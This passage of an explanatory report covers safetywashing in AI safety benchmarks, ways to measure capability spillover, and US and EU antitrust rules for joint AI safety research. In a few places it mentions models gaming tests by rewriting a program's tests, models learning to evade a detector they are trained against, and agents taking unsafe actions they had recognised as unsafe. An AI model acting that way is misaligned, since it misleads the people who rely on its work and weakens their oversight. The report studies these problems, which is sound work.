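| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. ETHICS, TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and GPQA all exceeded that, so by this measure they were hard to distinguish from capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations.

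The researchers suggested that the ethics tests may split because ETHICS measures whether a model recognises a moral consideration, while the sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI tests measure how it tends to behave. They warned readers not to rely on this distinction without measuring.

The low correlations are less certain than the high ones. If the 26 models were independent, an observed correlation of 80% would be compatible with a true value between about 58% and 91%, and one of 30% with a true value between about −12% and 63%. But eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so they were not really independent. MACHIAVELLI scores also barely varied between models, and a rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are.

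### Later checks

Research from 2026 supports the general warning but makes individual correlations look fragile. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Among capability benchmarks, tests of reasoning often agreed with tests of knowledge as closely as with one another.

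Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score, which developers report as a measure of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. This closely matches the earlier study by Ren and colleagues, which found a 76.8% capability correlation for the BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

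They also found that benchmarks with a similar format, such as multiple choice, sometimes gave more similar results than benchmarks on the same subject. A low correlation with capability is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark measures safety well, since the benchmark may measure safety badly or measure something else. Ren and colleagues also cautioned that a low correlation is little indication of a benchmark's quality.

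*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, which act through tools. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell which records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge scores and general knowledge depended on the scoring method. It was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared. The second correlation had been 0.85 with nine models, before the researchers increased the number to 20.

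They also saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks disappear in a larger sample. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models but +0.02 among 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative. Two labs that test a handful of their own models could easily find a spurious correlation.

Some evidence also supports distinguishing a model's knowledge from its behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and reports that agents in several of them recognised an unsafe action and took it anyway. Several benchmarks also gave preliminary evidence that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

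### Why a correlation does not measure spillover

A correlation between capability and safety scores across models shows what a safety benchmark measures, but not how a safety technique affects capabilities. A high correlation suggests that making a model more capable tends to raise its safety score, whereas spillover is the effect of safety work on capability. For example, a developer could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by training it on the test questions, and the model might be no better at anything else. Resistance to flattery was lower in more capable models, but a technique that increased it could still make a model more useful by getting it to correct a customer's mistakes.

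Ren and colleagues' work on calibration illustrates the difference. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, combines calibration with accuracy. For a model that states a confidence $c$ in each answer, it can take this form:

$$\text{Brier}=E\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]+E\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big]$$

The function $a(c)$ is the share of answers that are right when the model states confidence $c$. Lower scores are better. The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as a model becomes more reliably right.

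A more accurate model can get a better Brier score even if its calibration is worse. A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it scores 0.0925, and lower scores are better. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between better Brier scores and higher accuracy. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they used only the square root of the score's calibration term.

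Within one model, the Brier score can still isolate calibration. If a model is right 60% of the time but claims 80% confidence, its score is 0.28, of which 0.04 comes from miscalibration. A technique that lowers its confidence to 60% without changing its accuracy reduces the score to 0.24, so the whole improvement is in calibration. The benchmark can therefore be a good way to evaluate a technique even if it is a poor way to compare two companies' models.

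Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep to fixed-model comparisons once a benchmark became popular. Early work on recognising corrupted images used measures that adjusted for general capability, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues therefore preferred measures that exclude capability by design. Two labs working together can instead require fixed-model comparisons in their contract.

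### Measuring spillover with a fixed model

To measure spillover directly, a researcher would start with one model and make two copies. One copy gets the safety technique, and the other gets the same amount of ordinary training. The researcher then gives both copies the same safety and capability tests:

$$\Delta_S=S(M_T)-S(M_0),\qquad \Delta_C=C(M_T)-C(M_0)$$

$M_T$ is the copy with the technique, $M_0$ is the comparison copy, and $S$ and $C$ are safety and capability scores. $\Delta_S$ is the safety gain and $\Delta_C$ is the spillover. The comparison copy is needed because any extra training may raise scores. If a model scores 60 on coding at first, 63 after ordinary training and 64 after safety training, the spillover is 1 point, not 4. The researcher should also repeat the training several times, since scores from two runs of the same method can differ by a point or more.

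*ReSI* (2026) comes close to this design. It applied a safety training method to four models and recorded both kinds of change. Three of the models matched or improved their earlier scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and their scores on a broad knowledge test changed by −0.9 to +2.3 points. The fourth, Ministral, declined more on reasoning and knowledge. All four scored 1.3 to 2.1 points lower on following precise instructions.

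These results show little sign of a general capability gain, although the comparisons rest on single runs. Customers might notice a change that exam-style scores don't measure, in how often the models answer harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. Qwen's rate rose from 96% to 98.8% and DeepSeek's from 96.4% to 98.4%, while the rates of the other two models each fell by 2.8 points.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that capability and safety gains are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability more than an increase in general capability would predict, which also suggests that safety training can have effects of its own.

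Fixed-model experiments can also miss effects that depend on model size. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, the effect on standard tests differed between small and large models, so researchers who tested only a small model could misjudge even the direction of the spillover. Two companies testing jointly can avoid exposing their own products by using an open model that neither sells, but the result may not carry over to a much larger model.

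The experiment also tests a technique only for its original goal, although a rival may use it for another. To test for this, the researcher would need to train a third copy of the model by the same method towards a commercial goal. Even with a third copy, the experiment could not measure safety research that produces nothing to apply to a model, such as the discovery of induction heads.

### Ranking research areas by risk

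Without measurements, people rely on judgement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas in which rival states such as the US and China might work together. It considers whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw.

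| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and research software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
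| Evaluations, such as tests for dangerous capabilities | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less risky because this work mostly involves confirming or writing down what the parties already know. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Evaluations can reveal more because they often involve capability elicitation. The researchers' example is the instruction to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions for some reasoning models.

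These ratings are the researchers' reasoned opinions, and they did not measure spillover in any of the areas. They did not advise against cooperating on evaluations, and they thought that sharing the software that runs tests would avoid much of the risk that comes with sharing methods that strengthen a model.

Evaluation also seems to be the safety work that rival companies share most often, judging by public examples such as OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models and the Frontier Model Forum's test datasets.

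The ratings are more useful for judging what a partner could learn than whether an agreement is lawful. An antitrust lawyer would rank the work differently. For instance, a protocol for a coordinated pause reveals few technical secrets but may create more legal risk than a shared test. Verifying a competitor's computing power could also disclose its plans.

### Why it helps to know whether spillover exists

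Spillover also affects how much a lab must give up to do safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that initially devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. A regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe without depriving customers of too much service or delaying new capabilities too long.

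In the versions of the model with spillover, the speed of capability research relative to the starting position is

$$\left(\frac{x+0.2s}{x_0+0.2s_0}\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $x$ and $s$ are the current shares for capability and safety research, and $x_0$ and $s_0$ are the starting shares. The 0.2 means a unit of computing power used for safety research does a fifth as much for capabilities as a unit used for capability research. If the lab raises safety from 5% to 14.5% by taking computing power from customers, capability research speeds up by about 2%, whereas without spillover its speed would not change.

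Gan asks how well a regulator could do by setting fixed shares before learning how safety research works. Across ten versions of the model without spillover, not knowing this raised the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points. With spillover, the increase reached 5.9 points in one of the main cases. The regulator could have avoided that increase by knowing whether spillover existed, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it.

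When safety research also advances capabilities, customers get improved models sooner, so the research causes less lost service. A regulator who knew about this spillover could therefore require more safety research.

The 0.2 and the risk figures are assumptions, so the result doesn't measure how large spillover is, but it does show why measuring spillover could be worthwhile. The records needed to do so barely exist. Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

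### Could anyone have predicted the spillovers?

People could often see that a safety method might improve capabilities, but they misjudged how much it would matter or how long that would take. The general usefulness of RLHF was foreseeable in 2017, but its commercial importance was not, and Paul Christiano still played it down in early 2023. The path from induction heads through H3 to today's open models was even harder to foresee. OpenAI hoped that step-by-step grading would spread because it improved performance, but DeepSeek rejected it because it required too many resources.

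These examples are also selected with hindsight. People remember RLHF because it changed an industry, and there is no comparable list of safety techniques that had little impact. Ren and colleagues do cite several methods that made image recognition more robust without necessarily raising general capability. A fair test of foresight would need to include many such cases.

The missing cases matter because large spillovers may be rare. Suppose 10 of 200 safety techniques eventually have a major effect on products. A good reviewer flags 8 of those 10, but also flags 57 (30%) of the other 190. Only 8 of the 65 flagged techniques, or about 12%, have a major effect. A joint project that excluded every flagged technique would lose 57 harmless ones and still include two that have major effects.

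Ren and colleagues are more pessimistic about intuition. For most areas of safety research they set out plausible arguments on both sides, then showed that tests within the same area often differed in how they correlated with capabilities. For example, similar verbal arguments had seemed to apply to all tests of robustness to hostile inputs. But an older test built from deliberately difficult questions had a capability correlation of 81.5%, while three tests of resistance to jailbreaks ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%.

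This shows that a clever argument is poor evidence of whether safety work advances capabilities, but it doesn't show that informed people cannot predict this, because the researchers did not collect and score forecasts. They also made a correct prediction themselves. They skipped the usual arguments about tests of weapons-related knowledge because the tests "obviously" had a negative correlation with capability, and the measured correlations ranged from −81.1% to −87.5%. That was an easy case, since a model gets a lower safety score for knowing more, but it suggests that intuition can work when the link between a test and a capability is direct.

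A better study would ask researchers to give probabilities for the results of a series of fixed-model experiments beforehand, then compare their forecasts with the actual results. Independent forecasters would be important because someone who wants to continue a project has a reason to believe that it helps safety more than capabilities, and a company that wants access to a rival's technique has a reason to call it harmless.

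Short-term forecasts may also be easier. In 2017 a reviewer would have had to foresee much better language models and a popular chat product. By early 2022, months before ChatGPT, a reviewer could have relied mostly on the InstructGPT results rather than intuition.

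## How laws and institutions define AI safety research

Lawmakers and companies have to decide which joint work to allow, but nobody can yet reliably predict capability spillover. They can define permitted work by activity (such as testing models or exchanging data), by the risk it addresses, by the partners' purpose, or by its measured effect on capabilities. A project often qualifies under one definition but not another, and some definitions allow the work that most improves a product.

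### Activity

The main US statute on joint research is the U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993). It began in 1984 as a law on research alone. Congress added joint production in 1993 and standard-setting bodies in 2004. If a project qualifies as a "joint venture" under the Act, a court has to use the rule of reason and cannot condemn the project under the per se rule. Partners can form such a venture to:

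- analyse, experiment or systematically study "phenomena or observable facts"
- develop or test basic engineering techniques
- turn findings into prototypes and demonstrations, including "experimental production and testing of models"
- make a product or provide a service, and test it
- collect, exchange and analyse information about research or production

Felstead cites the clause that mentions "models" to argue that the Act would probably protect joint red-teaming protocols and shared measures of robustness, although in 1984 the word presumably meant physical models.

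The definition leaves out some conduct even when it is part of a qualifying project:

- exchanging information on costs, prices, sales, profits, marketing or distribution that the project does not reasonably require
- exchanging information on the partners' separate production, with the same exception
- most agreements about marketing or supplying products, or about production outside the venture
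- agreements that limit a partner's other research or its separate inventions, unless the partners reasonably need them to protect confidential information
- dividing up a market

An exclusion does not make the conduct illegal. It removes the Act's protection, and ordinary antitrust law applies.

Neither list distinguishes safety from capabilities. Joint work on how models deceive people and joint work on making models better at coding both count as research. The Act does treat some information about capabilities differently, depending on whether the partners need it for their research. If one lab tells the other that its next model can work unaided for a week, and the partners need to know this to design a test, it is research information. If the lab also shares a launch date that the testers do not need, sharing the date looks more like an exchange about marketing or distribution.

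The guarantee of rule-of-reason review covers only people "making or performing a contract", so it may not cover researchers who share notes informally. Just Security published an argument that AI security work often moves too fast for formal contracts. That is a fair objection to writing a contract for each new discovery, but a general agreement signed in advance might cover many later exchanges.

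Partners can also limit the damages they would owe in an antitrust lawsuit by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The agencies then publish the partners' names and a general description of the work. A plaintiff who lost $10 million could recover $10 million plus interest and legal costs, instead of the usual $30 million. The limit applies only to conduct within the scope of the notification. A venture that described its work as testing models for hacking ability could not rely on the limit if a competitor sued over a coding assistant that the partners had also developed.

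A coordinated pause would probably fall outside the 1993 Act because it would restrict what the partners produce. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), published after Anthropic raised the possibility of a verified pause, warns that antitrust law might prevent one. Felstead has proposed amending the Act to permit limits on output that respond to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, if the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

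### Risk and purpose

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. It defines the permitted work by risk and purpose together. The text from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling, weaponising or deploying AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
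- AI substantially helping someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure, with a probable significant effect on security or public health
- AI substantially reducing people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- AI improving itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above
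- unauthorised access to AI that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

This is much narrower than what most researchers mean by AI safety. The list excludes bias, flattery and false medical advice, except where they contribute to one of its six items.

The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation between companies: exchanging information or assistance about a listed risk, and agreeing to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff. In a lawsuit, a company would have to show that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. The definition of that phrase allows other purposes to account for "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action", but doesn't give a percentage.

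A company that receives information or assistance must also use it for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. This condition applies to the recipient, so a lab that shares a tool in good faith would not automatically lose its protection if the other lab misused it. In a two-way exchange, each lab would have to meet the condition for whatever it received.

Before starting a coordinated delay, companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for a delay. The public would not see the notice, and the department could use it only in deciding whether to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. If the companies proved good faith and exclusive purpose, the department could apparently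 get an injunction only by showing that their conduct would probably increase the listed risks overall; showing harm to competition would not be enough.

The bill also says its protection for exchanging information does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. These exclusions do not apply to coordinated delays. Companies would still have to show that a delay was exclusively about a listed risk, which would be hard if it also set prices. But an agreement to withhold a new model from certain customers could be both a boycott and a limit on release, and the bill does not specify which rule would apply.

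Latta had offered a version of the exemption in June as an amendment to another House bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* protected exchanges of information and assistance for "coordinating strategies" to reduce risk through delay. The July bill goes further by protecting agreements to delay.

The bill has not become law. Each chamber sent its version to its judiciary committee, and neither committee appears to have acted on it. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists the Senate version as in committee. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. It is unclear whether that exemption survived later negotiations.

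### Two earlier models for the bill

The bill follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange signs of a cyber attack, defensive measures and related help without violating antitrust law. They must do so "for cybersecurity purposes", but these need not be their only purposes. The exemption works fairly well for information such as the internet address of a server sending malicious software, because a competitor can do little with the address except block it. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 law already covers relevant AI safety research, but thinks it is too uncertain for labs to rely on.

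The 2015 law has also needed repeated renewal. MeriTalk reported that a temporary extension would expire on 30 January 2026. The law was apparently still in effect in June, when ArcaMax described a House draft that would extend it through fiscal year 2035. Political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal.

The Law Reform Institute adapted the 2015 exemption to AI in a draft legislative proposal dated May 2025. As Felstead quotes it, the draft protects exchanges "for the purpose of preventing, investigating, or mitigating a frontier model risk". It has no exclusive-purpose test, but the Justice Department and the FTC could seek an injunction against any anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. The institute later advised the sponsors of the 2026 bill, which is stricter about purpose but gives enforcers less power to stop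 anticompetitive conduct once a company has proved its purpose.

### Institutional definitions

AI organisations describe their safety work more loosely than any of these laws do. The Frontier Model Forum, as quoted by Felstead, is "dedicated to advancing the safe development and deployment of frontier AI systems". Because the phrase includes development, it could cover almost any work that improves a model, provided the developer also considers the new model safer.

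The developers' own statements are at least as broad. OpenAI's charter commits it to "build safe and beneficial AGI", meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic says its research is about "the opportunities and risks of AI", and Google DeepMind refers to "a holistic approach to responsibility and safety". The developers wrote these statements to describe their missions, not to set the scope of a joint project. If a contract borrowed their wording, either partner could claim that nearly all of its research was within scope.

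The UK government's AI Security Institute shows why an institution might count the study of capabilities as safety research. According to Just Security, the institute found that models with downloadable weights were 6 to 10 months behind closed models in hacking ability in 2025, but only 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026. A government needs such estimates to know how long it has to prepare, and the institute can produce them only by studying what the best models can do.

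### Measured effect

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues proposed a different kind of definition, which counts a goal as safety research only if experiments can separate progress towards it from general improvements in capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, for example, would qualify if models did not become more resistant simply by becoming more capable.

This test has an advantage over the Forum's language, because a lab could not qualify merely by describing its work as safe. But the partners need a rule before they start, when they may have nothing to measure. The result can also change with the choice of models and scoring method, and a competitor can still use a technique that passes the test to pursue a commercial goal.

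### Four projects under each definition

Two labs might consider these projects:

- exchanging preference data from red-teaming
- agreeing on an elicitation protocol that specifies the tools, prompts and number of attempts to use when testing a model's hacking ability
- building an interpretability toolkit that looks inside a model for signs of deception
- developing a watermark, a hidden pattern in generated text or images that a detector can recognise

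All four projects fit the Forum's description of its purpose, but the results vary more under the other definitions. Courts do not appear to have applied any of the definitions to projects like these, so the table gives only the likely results.

| Project | 1993 Act | 2015 cybersecurity law | 2026 bill | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Covered as exchange of research information | Covered only if the data describes cyber threats | Covered for the six risks, if the recipient limits other uses | Passes for resistance to jailbreaks, fails for general helpfulness |
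| Elicitation protocol | Covered as testing | Doubtful | Covered, if the recipient limits other uses | The goal may pass, but the methods raise capability |
| Interpretability toolkit | Covered as research | Doubtful | Covered for detecting loss of control, doubtful for general use | Depends on how each lab uses it |
| Watermark | Covers the research, but not an agreement to use it in products | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Passes |

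The 2026 bill covers the elicitation protocol more clearly than the watermark, although the protocol is more commercially valuable. Testing for offensive cyber weapons is one of the bill's clearest purposes, but the protocol may contain a lab's best methods for getting more out of a model. A watermark does not make a model better at reasoning or coding, but the problems it usually addresses, such as fake photographs and machine-written essays, are not among the six risks. The bill might cover a watermark that helped labs detect whether a Chinese company had trained on their models' outputs.

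A watermark works best if every major developer adopts it, but an agreement on what the labs' products must contain is outside the 1993 Act's definition of a joint venture. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's questions suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. The Act protects such organisations if they have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process, but it does not extend that protection to the companies taking part.

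Preference data is harder to classify because one dataset can contain several kinds of judgement. In a batch of 10,000 comparisons, 3,000 might train a model to refuse help with pathogens and 7,000 might train it to answer ordinary medical questions well. The 1993 Act could cover labs exchanging the whole batch. Under the 2026 bill, the labs would be safer sharing only the 3,000, because the other 7,000 would be hard to describe as an insubstantial part of the exchange.

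### Whether "exclusive purpose" can fit a dual-use technique

If a lab shares a deception detector solely so that its rival can audit a dangerous model, it may satisfy the 2026 bill's test even though it knows the detector could also improve a product, because a side effect is not necessarily a purpose. On this reading, the bill does not require the technique itself to be free of capability benefits.

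The lab would still have to prove its purpose, and companies usually have more than one. Its safety team might want fewer deceptive models while its product team wants fewer mistakes in customers' answers. Emails from both teams could become evidence. OpenAI's researchers gave both kinds of reason for grading maths solutions step by step. A lab that shared a similar method for both reasons would have trouble arguing that the performance benefit was insubstantial.

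The rules on reuse are easier to apply to some techniques than to others. A lab can keep a file of attacks on a server that only its security staff can access, and log each use. It can run a detector during audits and bar the training team from using the detector's scores. But if the shared method is a better way to prompt a model, the researchers who learn it will remember it when they work on something else. The bill requires controls that limit other uses, which is more realistic than requiring labs to prevent them.

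Training is the hardest case. When a lab trains its assistant on shared preference data, the same changes to the model may make it refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones more clearly. No internal control can keep the first improvement without the second. The lab could use the data only on research models, but then its customers would not get the safety benefit.

"Exclusive purpose" can therefore work reasonably well for tests, warnings and detectors that a lab uses separately from its products. For training methods, a strict reading would exclude much of the most useful safety work, while a lenient one would allow almost any method if the companies kept the right records. The looser wording of the 2025 draft would avoid excluding useful safety work, but it would make it even easier for other methods to qualify.

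### The case for an exemption

The strongest practical argument is that legal review can take too long. A researcher who finds a dangerous weakness may need to call a counterpart at another lab that day, but the company's lawyers first have to work through a legal test that depends heavily on the facts. According to Just Security, the law is not clear enough for lawyers to let researchers contact each other directly, and small companies have less money for legal review. Getting a business review letter from the Justice Department often takes months.

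Agency guidance would still leave companies open to private and state lawsuits, and the history of the 2015 law suggests that guidance may not reassure them enough. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress still thought legislation was necessary, and passed it 20 months later. The law's antitrust exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but its supporters think it made companies far more certain about what they could share.

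Some useful cooperation involves more than sharing information. Suppose several labs want to give the government 90 days to examine a new model, when a voluntary federal scheme provides for 30. Any lab that did this alone could lose two months of sales to its competitors. An agreement among them would remove that disadvantage, but it would also look like a limit on output.

### The case against

Hanley and Rao call the AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The companies do stand to gain from less competition, and a delay that gives safety teams more time can also let a company earn more from its current model. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel thought the developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation that sets rules in advance.

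Others on the panel objected to using a statute. One warned that new technology could make the rules obsolete and that short-term politics could shape them, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. The same expert feared that accepting safety as an excuse for harming competition would invite similar claims for other social goals. The 2026 bill has no expiry date, so the first objection applies to it. It limits the excuse to six risks, which partly addresses the second, though future Congresses could add more.

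Felstead supports an exemption but thinks most safety collaboration is probably legal under current law. An exemption for exchanges of information would therefore mainly provide certainty, and it would do fairly little harm to competition. But an exemption for coordinated delays would permit conduct that may now be illegal, and the bill's safeguards are weakest there. A time limit and a public summary of each delay would make this exemption easier to defend.

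### Safe harbours in agency guidance

A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which enforcers promise not to challenge an agreement, or presume that it is lawful. The withdrawn guidelines from 2000 had one for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would help the leading AI labs, because there are so few. If three of them worked together, they would need three comparable efforts outside the group.

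He suggests that new guidelines could instead include an express safe harbour for AI safety research, or state that the agencies will judge such work under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center also favours the rule of reason, with safe harbours where appropriate, and wants the agencies to build on the 1993 Act. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) called the agencies' inquiry into new guidance "proactive and welcome". A safe harbour would still need a definition of safety research. The agencies could avoid the exclusive-purpose problem by listing specific arrangements, such as exchanging attacks on released models, and updating the list as techniques change.

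## Taking joint results into products: exploitation rules and licence limits

Suppose two AI developers, Lab A and Lab B, jointly build a detector for models that game their tests. A model asked to repair a program might rewrite the program's tests so that the broken code passes. The detector reads a record of the model's work and estimates the probability that the model cheated. Both labs first use the detector only to check finished models. Then each wants to use the detector's score as a reward signal when training its next coding assistant, because customers will pay more for an assistant that fixes faults than for one that hides them.

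Using the detector to train a product is a form of exploitation, which means making, licensing or selling something based on research results. Antitrust law is stricter at this stage because the labs' assistants compete with each other. During the research, the main danger to customers was that each lab would stop developing its own detector. Once the labs agree on how to use the detector in products, they can also agree on what each product does, who may buy it and what it costs. In *Horizontal Agreements*, a guide to the UK and EU rules, Kiani calls exploitation the more "risk-prone" stage.

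In the US, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 covers building and testing the detector together, but excludes most marketing agreements. The EU has more detailed rules.

### The EU exemption for joint research

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they produce efficiencies, give consumers a fair share of them, contain only the restrictions needed to achieve them, and leave substantial competition in the market. The European Commission issues block exemptions, which presume that whole categories of agreement meet these conditions. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) is the block exemption for joint research. An agreement outside it can still be legal, but the partners have to show that the agreement either doesn't restrict competition or meets the conditions individually.

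The regulation defines exploitation broadly to include making or distributing products from the research, applying technologies from it, and licensing the rights or passing on the know-how needed for either. Exploitation is joint if the partners use a common team, jointly hand the work to a third party, or divide it between them. Dividing it includes limiting each other's use of the results by territory, customer or field of use.

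If Labs A and B each take a copy of the detector and use it as they like, they are exploiting it separately. If they agree that A will use it for coding assistants and B for medical ones, they are exploiting it jointly, even if they never work together again. A mutual promise not to train on it is harder to classify. It fits the definition because each lab is limiting the other, but the regulation calls this category "specialisation", which suggests that the partners do different things.

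The classification affects what the labs have to share. If they exploit the results separately, each must give the other access to any pre-existing know-how that is indispensable for doing so. It can charge a fee, but not one so high that it effectively blocks access. If the detector works only with Lab A's private method for recording a model's internal activity, Lab B could claim access to that method too. If the labs exploit the results jointly, this duty doesn't apply, but they may include only results that are indispensable to the product or technology and that either qualify as know-how or have intellectual property protection.

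### Market share and time limits

Competing partners qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%. The relevant market depends on what the detector is for. If it only monitors models, and nobody sells anything similar, it may create a new market where no limit applies. If the labs plan to train on it, their next assistants could become "contract products", a term that includes anything made by applying the joint technology. Those assistants compete with the ones already on sale, so the labs would probably have to combine their shares of the assistant market.

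Companies calculate their market shares from the value of sales, or from sales volume if they lack value figures. If they have neither, they can use other reliable information, such as research spending. Two of the largest developers could easily exceed 25% together, so the same detector might qualify as a monitoring tool but not as a training tool.

The European Commission's regulation sets these conditions for competing partners whose results they exploit jointly:

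| Period | Condition |
|---|---|
| During the research | Combined share of no more than 25% when they sign |
| First seven years after the resulting product or technology goes on the EU market | No new market-share test |
| After seven years | Combined share stays at or below 25% |
| If the share later rises above 25% | Protection lasts for two more calendar years after the year in which it does |

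The regulation expires on 30 June 2035. If the labs first market a product based on the detector after June 2028, its seven-year exemption period will outlast the regulation. New rules might include a transition period, as the current ones did. The European Commission's *Block Exemptions* page lists two extra years for agreements that qualified only under the previous regulation.

Market share is a poor measure of competition to invent something that nobody sells yet. The European Commission's *Explanatory Note on the Main Changes* (2023) points out that companies with no competing products can still be competitors in innovation. Authorities can withdraw the exemption from an agreement that would substantially restrict such competition. The UK is stricter, and partners competing to create something new qualify only if at least three comparable research efforts exist besides their own. The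 Commission considered a similar condition for the EU but dropped it after critics objected that companies may not know what research their competitors are doing, according to *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), a briefing by the law firm VBB.

### What the partners may not agree

Each lab must have full access to the final results as soon as they are available, both for further research and for exploitation. Some terms also cost the whole agreement its exemption, whatever the partners' market share:

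- limits on a partner's other research, alone or with third parties, in a field unconnected with the project
- limits on such research in the project's own field or a connected one after the joint work has finished
- limits on output or sales, apart from certain terms tied to joint exploitation
- fixing the prices or licence fees that others pay, unless the partners distribute or license jointly
- most bans on accepting unsolicited orders from particular territories or customers
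- certain limits on active selling, and obstacles to resale within the EU

Gavin (2023), in *New Block Exemption For R&D Agreements*, says the rule against restricting the parties' research after a project ends applies to connected fields. The regulation also applies it to the project's own field, so Lab A could not then stop Lab B from building a better detector.

The labs could set up a joint company to license the detector to other developers and agree on the licence fee, but they could not agree on prices for assistants that they trained with the detector and sold separately.

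The exemption also does not cover a promise to refuse licences to outsiders, unless the agreement provides for at least one partner to exploit the results commercially in the EU. If the labs use the detector only for internal checks, the exemption would probably not cover a promise to keep it from smaller developers. The rest of the agreement could still qualify if the labs can separate that promise from it.

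### A promise not to do capability research

Now suppose the labs consider promising to do no capability research for five years, to prevent their safety project from speeding up capabilities. That would clearly be a prohibited limit on independent research. The labs can restrict capability research only if it is connected with test-gaming, and then only until the joint work ends.

The labs could make a narrower promise not to use the detector, or anything else the project produces, for capability research. Kiani gives a ban on using the results for further research after the project as an example of a hardcore restriction, which removes the exemption from the whole agreement. A lawyer could argue that the narrower promise leaves the freedom to do research intact, because each lab could still do capability research by other means. Even if a court accepted that argument, the promise would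 conflict with the separate duty to give full access to the results. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors confirm that partners cannot restrict access for further research, and the regulation makes no exception for safety.

The labs could still ask for an individual assessment of their agreement's benefits, but Kiani considers it nearly impossible in most cases to show benefits large enough to outweigh a hardcore restriction. Their best argument would be that the detector will keep working only if neither lab trains on it, because training a model against a detector may teach the model to evade it. That might justify a ban for as long as the labs use the detector as a test, but not a permanent ban on capability research.

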